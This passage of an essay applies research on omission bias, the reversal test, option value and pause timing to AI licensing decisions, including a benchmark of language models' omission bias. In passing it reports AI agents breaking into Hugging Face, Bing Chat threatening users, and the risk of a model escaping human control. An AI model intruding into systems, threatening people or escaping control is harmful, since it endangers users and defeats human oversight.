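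These results do not rule out status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred the combination they had, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the less reliable service at a lower price. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred what they had, and 5.8 per cent preferred the better service at a higher price. Both groups only had to state a preference, so reluctance to act is a poor explanation for their choices. Some customers may have bought generators or chosen appliances to suit their existing service, which would be a good reason to keep it.

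Whether status quo bias or omission bias is stronger matters for AI policy because models are improving so fast that the world will change even if a legislature leaves its rules alone. If status quo bias were the main influence on legislators, they might want to slow development. But if Ritov and Baron are right that people are drawn to inaction, legislators may keep preferring to wait even as the status quo changes.

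### How much the experiments can support

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, combined 49 measured effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. On average, people judged or treated harm through omission more leniently than harm through action by 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. At that average, a randomly chosen judgement of an action would be harsher than a randomly chosen judgement of an omission about five times in eight. The true effect could be nearly twice as large, or too small to notice in everyday life.

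The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. A board that waits is making a decision, so the evidence is stronger on how the public will judge the board afterwards than on whether it will prefer to wait. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print studies that find an effect, gave mixed results, although the effect survived most corrections. Feldman also took part in the 2020 replication, so the two recent papers are less independent than they look.

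Critics have concentrated on the vaccination studies. Connolly and Reb use the subtitle of *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* to question both the "omission" and the "bias". According to Jamison and colleagues, Connolly and Reb think vaccination is too complicated a moral question for a clean test, because some people will not consider any option that might kill a child. They also object to asking people to weigh one small probability against another, and think a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be clearer.

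A survey of real parents gives some support to the critics. Asch and colleagues received replies from 103 readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against whooping cough vaccination. Those who refused the vaccine for their children were more likely to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. A parent who believes that may be wrong about the vaccine, but she is trying to choose the safer option. Likewise, a legislator who expects licensing to do more harm than good is not showing omission bias when she votes against it.

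The replication answers one criticism, that the effect appears only when people can compare both versions. It does so for judgements of John and the witness, but not for decisions that participants made themselves. The evidence that people wrongly prefer inaction in their own decisions is therefore weaker, and it depends heavily on decisions about vaccines.

People sometimes favor action instead. In football, Bar-Eli and colleagues found that goalkeepers almost always dive to one side for a penalty, though they would save more shots by staying in the middle. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, explain such reversals by what people regard as normal. People usually regret a bad result more when they acted than when they did nothing. But in experiments by Zeelenberg and colleagues, that pattern weakened and even reversed when a loss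 had come just before the choice, because people then expected a response. Participants in the tennis and accident study also expected slightly more regret after inaction, although they blamed it less. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that subjects always judged an act more harshly than an omission when the worse outcome followed, but the difference shrank or reversed when the better outcome followed.

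Responsibility also seems to matter. Ritov and Baron report that subjects favour action over inaction when someone is in charge of the people a decision affects. This gives reason to doubt that regulators are biased towards waiting. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an official responsible for AI faced a recent loss and a public that expected a response, and both conditions favour action.

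Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and they answered questions about side effects, shares and salad dressing. Applying the results to legislators, funders and AI companies is an inference. It is a little safer because students were as reluctant to support a vaccination law as to vaccinate their own child. But legislators have advisers and months to think. They also face voters, whose attention could strengthen the fear of blame for acting or make legislators fear blame for inaction instead. The experiments give good reason to check whether omission bias contributes to a preference for waiting, but not to assume the answer.

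### Asking a language model whether to wait

A board that wants a neutral opinion may ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that language models showed more omission bias than people did, though they used only 13 pairs of stories and a few families of models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark, OMIT, with 218 pairs.

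In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model is asked whether to have him kill the deer. In the second, he is about to kill it unless somebody stops him, and the model is asked whether to stop him. A model that thinks the deer should die should answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and one that thinks it should live should answer the reverse. Answering no to both leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so it shows a preference for not intervening, which the benchmark counts as omission bias. Answering yes to both counts as action bias.

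| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Same outcome preferred both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

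Within each family, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the least of all eight, partly because it often chose to intervene in both versions. Lee and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat, GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and GLM-4.6, and found rates of omission bias from 6.0 to 25.2 per cent. None of the 13 models is as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so a board using a current model should not assume these figures apply to that model.

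The figures also overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues kept only stories on which simulated followers of five moral theories disagreed, because they expected these to bring the bias out. The average rate for the eight models was 30 per cent on the selected stories and about 17 per cent on stories drawn at random from the whole collection. The models also had to answer yes or no without explanation, whereas a model advising a board would normally set out reasons and conditions.

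Some attempts to correct omission bias made it worse. When Lee and colleagues asked the models to imagine the same situation with the default reversed, and then answer the original question, the average rate of omission bias rose from 30.0 to 56.7 per cent. Asking for a tentative answer, the best case against it and then a final answer also increased the bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to inaction early then generates arguments for it. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced the rate to 14.0 per cent, and asking them to state a moral principle first reduced it to 20.7 per cent, but action bias roughly doubled in both cases. With Llama-3.1-8B, stating a principle first raised omission bias to 89.6 per cent.

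The foundation's staff should therefore run the comparison themselves, rather than ask a model whether it is biased towards waiting or have it imagine the opposite case. In one conversation they describe a grant that will go to the coalition only if the board approves it, and ask whether the board should. In a fresh conversation they describe the same grant as one that will go out next month unless the board stops it, and ask whether the board should stop it. If the model advises leaving things alone both times, they have learned nothing from it about whether the grant should go out.

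### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test, which people can use to check their own opinions. They applied it to technologies that would raise human intelligence, which many people think would do more harm than good. The test is to ask these people whether lowering intelligence would be good. Most will say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Few of the many possible levels are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. People who reject both changes therefore owe an explanation, and if they have none, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

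For AI, the quantity could be the amount of outside checking a developer must accept before training a frontier model. A legislator who opposes more checking can ask herself whether she would want less. If she would, she passes the test, whatever one thinks of her view. If she wants neither, she has to explain why the present amount is about right.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several explanations that the legislator could adapt. Evolution may have tuned some features of the body, such as the size of the heart, and a conservative might say that experience has likewise tuned the law. But Bostrom and Ord point out that a taste for sugar stopped being useful once food became plentiful. Rules on frontier AI have had little time to be tuned, and what they regulate changes every year. The legislator might instead say that more checking could go badly wrong. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours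 leaving things alone only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains. Her best answer may be the cost of changing over, which may make it sensible for the United States not to adopt the metric system even if that system is better.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to deal with such drawbacks. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brains, and a safe treatment would permanently raise intelligence by the same amount. Surely people should take the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than they were at the start. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if people should welcome the higher intelligence then, there is a strong case for taking the treatment even if there had never been any poison.

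A version of the test for licensing might start with a court ruling that ends the voluntary checks companies now allow. A legislator agrees that a licensing law should replace them. Five years later, with the licensing law still in force, a higher court reverses the ruling and the voluntary checks return, so developers face more checking than they do today. If she would not repeal the law to return to today's level, she has some reason to support licensing now.

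The argument is weaker here than in the case of the poison, because Bostrom and Ord assumed that the treatment was cheap. After five years the legislature has already paid to set up a licensing office, and keeping an office is much cheaper than creating one. The legislator could consistently think that the extra checking is worth keeping but wasn't worth the cost of setting up. So when starting is expensive, the double reversal test doesn't fully account for the costs of change, though it does show whether she thinks more checking would be harmful in itself.

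Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to restate the test and clarify what it requires people to prove. He also thinks that defenders of the status quo can meet that requirement in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. He doubts one of their examples, in which a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, fails to foresee art, science and the other benefits of modern intelligence. Clarke accepts that greater intelligence would help the tribe live longer, but sees no good reason to think it would make them happier. An advocate of licensing who is sure that hesitant legislators cannot imagine its benefits should likewise check that she isn't overlooking its drawbacks.

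Bostrom and Ord limit the test to quantities that can vary continuously, and note that it gives a less definite answer when the proposed change is very large. It therefore suits questions of degree, such as how much computing power a training run may use before outsiders must inspect it, much better than it suits the question of whether to have a licensing law at all.

### A paired question about licensing

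For a yes-or-no question, the deer example is a better model than the reversal test. Someone who is unsure about licensing can imagine two countries that differ only in whether a licensing law is already in force. She decides whether to introduce the law in the country without it, and whether to abolish it in the country that has it.

| Introduce it if absent? | Abolish it if present? | What the answers suggest | An innocent explanation |
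|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A stable preference for licensing | None needed |
| No | Yes | A stable preference against licensing | None needed |
| No | No | Omission bias or status quo bias | Change costs more than it would gain |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias | The law's record, or some other fact, differs between the countries |

A stable preference can still be mistaken. For example, a legislator who would reject licensing in both countries because she has misread a report is wrong, but not because of omission bias.

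If she answers no to both questions, she needs to be asked another, because in both countries doing nothing also preserves the present law. She could be asked about a third country, where the law expires on 31 December unless the legislature renews it. If she would let it lapse, although she would not have abolished it, she seems to prefer inaction. If she would renew it, she seems either to prefer whatever the law already is or to be avoiding the trouble of change.

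The cost of changing over can be a good enough reason to leave things as they are. Suppose a licensing law would bring net benefits of *B* over the next ten years, before counting that cost. Introducing the law costs *S*, for drafting, hiring inspectors and teaching companies the rules. Abolishing it costs *D*, for winding up the office and cancelling licences. The law is worth introducing only if *B* is greater than *S*, and worth abolishing only if it does net harm greater than *D*. If *B* is between −*D* and *S*, anyone should reject both introducing the law and abolishing it.

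If *S* is $100 million, *D* is $40 million and *B* is $60 million, a legislator who would neither introduce nor abolish the law is consistent. If she puts *B* at $500 million and still answers no to both questions, costs of this size cannot explain her answers. Costs can never explain a yes to both, because *B* would have to be both negative and larger than the cost of introducing the law. A danger that the legislature could never repeal a bad law would count towards *S*, and might be its largest part.

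She may be tempted to raise *S* until she can justify the answer she already prefers. Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily overstate the burdens of transition, which arise once while the benefits continue, and that status quo bias can distort the estimates themselves. She could guard against this by writing down *S*, *D* and *B* before answering either question, or by getting them from someone with no opinion about licensing.

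The foundation has to decide about a delay as well as a law, so the two versions it compares should be about the delay. In the first, which follows the foundation's present rules, the coalition gets nothing until the board votes. In the second, the grant goes out on the first of next month unless the board votes to hold it for 12 months while researchers study licensing. Nobody has hired staff or spent money in either version, so the costs of change are nearly the same.

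If the board would vote to hold the automatic grant, it prefers to study first, and it can't fairly be accused of omission bias. If it would let that grant go out but won't vote for the same grant today, its preference for a study depends on which option requires a vote. This second result shows that the board has not yet found a good reason to wait, but not that it should fund the campaign now, since a biased board may still be right to wait.

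People who have just seen both versions will tend to make their answers match. The foundation could instead give each version to half of its staff, as Jamison and colleagues did with their participants. With only ten employees, though, the difference would have to be very large to rule out chance. The foundation could get a few more answers by sending several outside advisers one version each.

Advocates of licensing should take the same test. Someone who wants a licensing law because AI agents broke into Hugging Face can imagine that the law was already in force in July and the break-in happened anyway. If she would then want the legislature to scrap the law and try something else, she may mainly want somebody to do something, which is action bias. If she would keep the law and look for the gap the agents got through, her support for licensing does not come from that bias.

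## Weighing what is learned by waiting against what is lost

A board that would vote to hold back an automatic grant while researchers study licensing is doing more than avoiding a decision, but it may still be wrong to wait. Waiting makes sense only if the foundation can expect to learn enough in 12 months to make up for what it loses in that time. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, first in decisions about land and pollution and later in business investment.

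### Why an open choice has value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop an area of wilderness. Nobody can restore the land once it is cleared, but a community that leaves it alone this year can still build next year. If people may learn in the meantime how much they value the wilderness, leaving it alone has an extra value, because a community that has already built cannot act on what it learns. Someone who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving will miss this extra value and build too readily. Claude Henry made a similar argument in the same year.

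The OECD describes three conditions that must all hold: the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and there is an opportunity to learn more. If the foundation's staff already knew what licensing would do, they would have nothing to study. If they could cancel a campaign without lasting effects, they could fund it today and stop if bad news came. If the researchers had no realistic way of finding an answer, the staff would know no more next December than they do now.

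In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in a book on investment under uncertainty. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices first. It should therefore build only if it expects more than a bare profit, and how much more depends on what it could learn by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how this option value relates to the earlier one for the environment.

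Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time regardless of what anyone decides. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption fits part of the foundation's study, since researchers can find out how licensing has worked in aviation or medicine whether or not the coalition campaigns. It fits badly if the staff mainly want to know how legislators would respond to a serious campaign, because they may have to run one to find out.

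### Rinehart's case against early AI bills

In *The Value of Waiting* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025), Rinehart uses option value to argue against passing AI bills early. When technology runs ahead of the law in a new market, Rinehart argues, it is often better to leave the gap open and see where problems arise than to close it, as people often want legislators to do. Regulators hold a real option, the finance term for a right to act that they don't have to use yet. If they regulate now, they lose the flexibility to design a better rule later, and they should count that loss against the rule.

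He adds that existing law still governs AI during the wait. By his count, more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents already bear on AI, and agencies can also use their consumer protection and product recall powers. He grants that the regulator's flexibility burdens companies, which see it as uncertainty and often lobby for clear federal rules. But he thinks a badly designed state law adopted to provide certainty could leave them worse off.

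The argument establishes that a bill can be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs today. How much it supports waiting depends on existing powers. A recall, for example, works well for a faulty car but not for a model that thousands of people have copied. Rinehart also writes that for existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future, detection matters more than prevention. If so, legislators have a reason to pass at least the rules that let someone detect the danger, such as a duty to report accidents. The option to legislate later has value only while legislators can still use it, so a legislature that promised developers ten years without new rules would be giving it up.

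### Inaction can close options too

Doing nothing keeps every choice open in the wilderness example, but not with pollution. A government that controls a pollutant can relax the controls if it later learns that the damage was slight, but if it waits and the damage turns out to be permanent, it will have learned too late to prevent it. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models a case in which adopting the policy involves costs that nobody can recover, which is a reason to wait for better information, and the environmental damage is permanent, which is a reason to adopt the policy sooner.

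AI licensing is more like pollution than like the wilderness, because both acting and waiting can be hard to undo. A licensing law would have sunk costs, such as the inspectors' training and the systems companies build to comply, and legislators might not repeal it even if it failed, since rules tend to persist. But while legislators wait, a company may publish a dangerous model, and more businesses may come to depend on products that a later law would restrict. The coalition may also break up. The foundation therefore can't defend its study just by saying it keeps options open, because the campaign would also keep some open. It has to compare the options it would lose by funding the campaign now with those it would lose by waiting.

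The comparison depends on how likely a harm is as well as whether it is permanent. If a permanent harm is very unlikely during the 12 months, a good study may easily be worth the risk. An almost certain loss may matter more, even if the foundation could partly repair it.

### Working through the foundation's choice

Suppose the staff think there is a 60 per cent chance that the licensing campaign would do good, which they value at +100, and a 40 per cent chance that it would do harm, which they value at −80. Turning the campaign down is worth 0. All these numbers are invented. Funding the campaign now is worth

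0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 60 − 32 = 28.

Without any more information, the foundation should fund it.

Now suppose that a 12-month study would give the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether the truth is good or bad. The four possible results have these probabilities:

| | Report favours the campaign | Report opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign would do good | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% |
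| Campaign would do harm | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% |

A favourable report comes 56 per cent of the time, and it raises the chance that the campaign would do good to 48/56, or about 86 per cent. The foundation then funds it. An unfavourable report comes 44 per cent of the time and lowers that chance to 12/44, or about 27 per cent. At 27 per cent the campaign is worth about −31, so the foundation turns it down and gets 0. The value of studying first is therefore

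0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 80 = 48 − 6.4 = 41.6.

The study improves the decision by 13.6, the difference between 41.6 and 28. If waiting had no other effect, the foundation should wait.

But the opportunity may close during the year, for example because the legislature drops the subject. If *q* is the chance that it closes, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 41.6, which is more than 28 only if *q* is below 1 − 28/41.6, or about 33 per cent. If waiting also costs 10 whatever the researchers report, perhaps because the foundation has to pay and supervise them, then waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 41.6 − 10, which is more than 28 only if *q* is below about 9 per cent.

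If a law that comes a year late does 90 units of good instead of 100, the foundation loses those 10 only when the campaign goes ahead and succeeds. Waiting is then worth 0.48 × 90 − 6.4, or 36.8, before counting the chance of closure, and the limit is about 24 per cent. The staff should therefore not treat a year's lost benefits as certain when they are unsure that the campaign will have any.

Crediting the study with everything it adds to waiting also overstates its benefit, because the foundation could fund now instead. Suppose the chance of closure is 20 per cent. Waiting is worth 33.3 with a study and 22.4 without one, so the study adds 10.9. But funding now is worth 28, so the foundation gains only 5.3 by waiting for the study. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, similarly distinguishes option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

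### Studies that cannot change the decision

A study that is right only 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing here. An unfavourable report would lower the chance that the campaign does good from 60 to 50 per cent, but the campaign would still be worth 50 − 40, or 10. The foundation would fund the campaign after either report, so it might as well do so now. If the board felt obliged to follow the report anyway, it would get 0.36 × 100 − 0.16 × 80, or 23.2, which is less than it would get with no study. With these numbers, a study has to be right more than about 65 per cent of the time before it can change a sensible board's decision.

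The staff's starting opinion matters as much as the quality of the study. If they were evenly divided, funding now would be worth 10 and the 80 per cent study would raise that to 32. They could therefore accept up to a 69 per cent chance of closure. If they already thought the campaign was 80 per cent likely to do good, the same study would be worthless, because even an unfavourable report would leave them at 50 per cent and they would still fund it.

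If a second study were as accurate as the first and independent of it, it could change the decision only after an unfavourable first report. A favourable second report would then raise the staff's estimate from 27 back to 60 per cent, and they would fund the campaign. After a favourable first report, an unfavourable second one would return the estimate to 60 per cent, where they would still fund it, so the second study would waste time. Yet boards may often want a second opinion mainly when the first report favours acting.

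The foundation could also fund the campaign and the study together, and stop the campaign if the report is unfavourable. Suppose a quarter of the campaign's effect, good or bad, would already have happened by then. The combined plan is worth

0.48 × 100 + 0.12 × 25 − 0.08 × 80 − 0.32 × 20 = 38.2.

Excluding the price of the study, which the foundation pays either way, waiting is better than this plan only if the chance of closure is below about 8 per cent. This result depends on being able to stop a campaign before it does most of its harm. A coalition that has only started to lobby can usually change its request, but a law already in force would be harder to stop.

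These sums are useful mainly for showing which numbers matter. The staff can often say whether an unfavourable report would change their vote, even when they cannot say whether the campaign has a 60 per cent chance of doing good. But the calculation helps little if they cannot give any probability at all.

### Evidence that does not arrive by itself

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act before the evidence is strong, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait, people may be left exposed to harm. Waiting is more attractive if the evidence will come anyway, but there is good reason to doubt that it will.

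*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that companies hold much of the relevant information and do not have to release it. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Lawyers also advise companies in general not to put dangers in writing, because plaintiffs may later use the documents in court. A legislature that waits for developers to volunteer such information may therefore learn much less in a year than it expects.

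A year without a disaster is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before the launch that destroyed it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that unlicensed models are dangerous, and that if they are, they will cause a visible disaster in one year out of ten. After a year without a disaster, she should lower her estimate only to 37.5 per cent (0.36/0.96). If she simply waits to see whether anything goes wrong, she will usually learn very little, because she learns much only in a year when a disaster happens.

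Casper and colleagues conclude that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate, depending on the kind of rule. A *substantive* rule limits what developers may do with their systems, while a *process* rule limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition facts on labels is a process rule. Limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing information.

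Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for such rules, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, because the worst likely result is that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. That is fair for registration but less so for outside assessments, which cost more and may expose trade secrets. They answer that leading developers had already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures voluntarily, but these measures could still burden smaller companies that had made no such promise.

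The foundation can use this distinction to divide the coalition's bill. Registration and incident reporting are process rules, and the staff have little reason to wait 12 months before supporting them. The power to refuse permission to train is substantive, and it is the part that might shelter large companies or drive training abroad. The foundation could fund a campaign for registration and reporting now while it studies the power to refuse permission. If the reporting rules passed, developers' reports would make that later decision easier.

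### Earlier demands for more proof

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have often asked for more evidence to avoid regulation. They quote, without names, a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a scientist who opposed action on climate change in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. All three statements say that the evidence does not yet justify action. The comparison is a good reason to ask who is demanding proof and what they would accept as proof, but not to conclude that everyone who demands it is wrong. Tobacco and climate change are famous because the feared harm was real, and a fair test would also include warnings about harms that never occurred.

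When the 1965 witness testified, tobacco companies were disputing evidence that people had already fallen ill. For some AI risks, such as a model that escapes human control and does great damage, much of the evidence does not exist yet. That makes it easier to believe that today's sceptics are sincere when they ask for more research, but it also means that the absence of past victims does not prove safety.

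Casper and colleagues particularly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others. The article proposed that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. It also set four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk (the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines). Casper and colleagues find the milestones too vague to tell when researchers have reached them. They also complain that five of the 17 authors had ties to companies, which the article did not disclose.

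The disagreement has since narrowed. By mid-2025 Bommasani and his co-authors were also saying that policymakers should act even while evidence is scarce. They now want governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith from bans and lawsuits. The two groups may still disagree about how strong the evidence must be to justify requiring a licence, but both would reject a plan in which the legislature waits and requires nothing in the meantime.

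### Whether the chance to pause will keep

Some people who want a pause in frontier AI development think companies should wait until a pause would be most useful. Their argument depends on a pause still being possible then. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds to Katja Grace's case for pausing as soon as possible. He takes human-level AI to mean a system that can do most jobs at least as well as a skilled person. Those who would wait for it say that AI is not catastrophically dangerous before then, and that such a system could help with safety research.

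Dickens thinks pausing AI development will get harder over time. Human-level AI would be so profitable that companies would lobby hard against stopping. An AI that could speed up safety research could also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person in a garage could do what once took a team of PhDs, inspectors would have a much harder time catching anyone who broke the pause. Society might also have changed so much by then that plans made today would no longer work. But he acknowledges that people who lose their jobs to AI may demand a pause, and he hopes this pressure will be strong.

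Others fear that pausing now would make it harder to pause later. A company that stops alone will fall behind its rivals if it pauses for longer than its lead. If it has a three-month lead and pauses for two months now, it has one month left for later. If governments stopped development for everyone and nothing seemed to come of it, voters might lose patience and refuse to support a second pause when the danger was greater.

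A third possibility is that the ability to pause grows with use. Supporters of an early pause argue that many people think a pause is impossible, and that one successful pause would prove them wrong. It would also leave behind inspectors, verification methods and officials who had done it before. People on both sides draw comparisons with the Covid pandemic. Governments learned to develop and distribute vaccines very quickly, but many voters became less willing to accept another lockdown.

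The record of 2026 is weak evidence for decay and growth over exhaustion. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused more than once, so neither company behaved as if it could pause only once. But we can learn little from these short, voluntary pauses about how voters would react to a long pause that a government imposed.

A government can also build the means of pausing while development continues, by registering large computing centres, training inspectors and negotiating a draft agreement. This uses up little patience and doesn't reduce any company's lead. Someone who thinks the right moment to pause is two years away should still want this work to start now, because international agreements usually take years. A licensing office could be one of the means of pausing. If it could order a halt later, the foundation should add the value of that option to the +100 it gives a successful campaign.

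### What delayed development costs people now alive

The calculations so far have mainly covered the safety gained by slowing AI development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes what could be lost by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, where a patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon but may also die while waiting.

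Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

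Few people face a choice between now and never, so he goes on to ask how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The delay that maximises expected life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

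or no delay at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Putting some values into the formula gives these delays:

| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Delaying an AI's launch by a year gives the average person about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before it, so waiting is worthwhile only if safety research is reducing the risk of catastrophe fast enough to compensate. When research achieves very little, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch at once, even at a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, because waiting would barely reduce that risk. Many readers will take this result as a reason to reject the model's assumptions.

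The most important assumption is that future generations don't count. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, and someone who cares about that would accept much longer delays. Introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom stresses that he has left the perspective that counts future generations, along with other important factors, for later work, and that finding the best date overall would require including them. Interests also differ among people alive now. The old and the sick have less time to wait, so they gain more from an early launch than healthy young people do.

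Bostrom thinks a pause of months or a few years would achieve most just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the real system. He warns that earlier pauses could backfire, for instance by moving development to secret or military projects. He adds that companies could keep improving their chips and methods during a pause, making progress explosive when it ends. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. But his late pause would need someone with the authority and skill to impose it, and if Dickens is right, that would be hard to arrange at the last minute. A person could therefore accept Bostrom's case against an early pause and still support building a regulator now.

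His argument concerns delays to development, but the foundation is considering a delay to a safety decision. The losses he describes belong in the foundation's estimate of what happens if licensing goes wrong, since a bad law might hold up medical research for years. They would be far smaller under a law that only required developers to register and report. Even when development is delayed, the delay isn't responsible for every death that occurs during it. About 7 million people die in six weeks, but delaying one company's model by six weeks would lose those lives only if it postponed a successful superintelligence by as long and that superintelligence would have saved them.

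Bostrom also worries that a short pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He describes a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge may think "not today", and think so again on each new date. Legislators can put off a safety rule in the same way, because in every session drafting it takes work now, while the harm from one more year without it seems small.

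## Judging inaction when nobody knows whether an action helps or harms

The calculations about the foundation's study assumed a 60 per cent chance that the licensing campaign would do good, but the staff may have no such estimate. They can see how licensing could stop a reckless training run, but also shelter the largest companies or send training abroad, and they may have no idea which effect would be larger. Not knowing whether an action does more good than harm is called sign uncertainty, and boards often treat it as a reason to do nothing.

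Uncertainty about whether an action helps or harms is not by itself a reason to prefer inaction. If funding the campaign, compared with turning it down, could be worth anything from −80 to +100, then turning it down, compared with funding it, could be worth anything from −100 to +80. Staff who say "we might make things worse" by funding it could say the same about turning it down. They may have other reasons to prefer inaction, for example that it is easier to reverse or that doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it, but they have to argue for those separately.

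### Safety measures that let the climber fall from higher

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe how a precaution could make things worse. A rock climber is certain to fall at some point. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk will not prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

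Cappelen and colleagues then apply the same reasoning to AI. Some safety failure is certain. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse, so nobody should provide the safety measures. They offer this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise they would give up.

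One objection is that the argument counts only the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack will kill 15 times as many people, but the total number of deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. You should obviously save the village. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters would happen, and that an early one might frighten people into taking precautions.

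The reply is reasonable, but it means that whether saving the village helps or harms depends on how much losing the village would lower the chance of losing the city. If it lowered that chance by more than half a percentage point, saving the village would lose more lives than it saved, because half a per cent of 400,000 is 2,000. No adviser could measure the effect precisely enough to tell whether it was slightly above or below half a point.

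Cappelen and colleagues also concede that some measures soften a fall as well as delaying it. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them on the way down. A duty to report accidents is more like a handle than like chalk, because hospitals and other developers could use the reports to limit the damage from the next failure. Refusing permission to train a model doesn't help the climber up at all. Even someone who accepted every premise would have no reason to leave AI development alone, because a climber who is certain to fall should be called down. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

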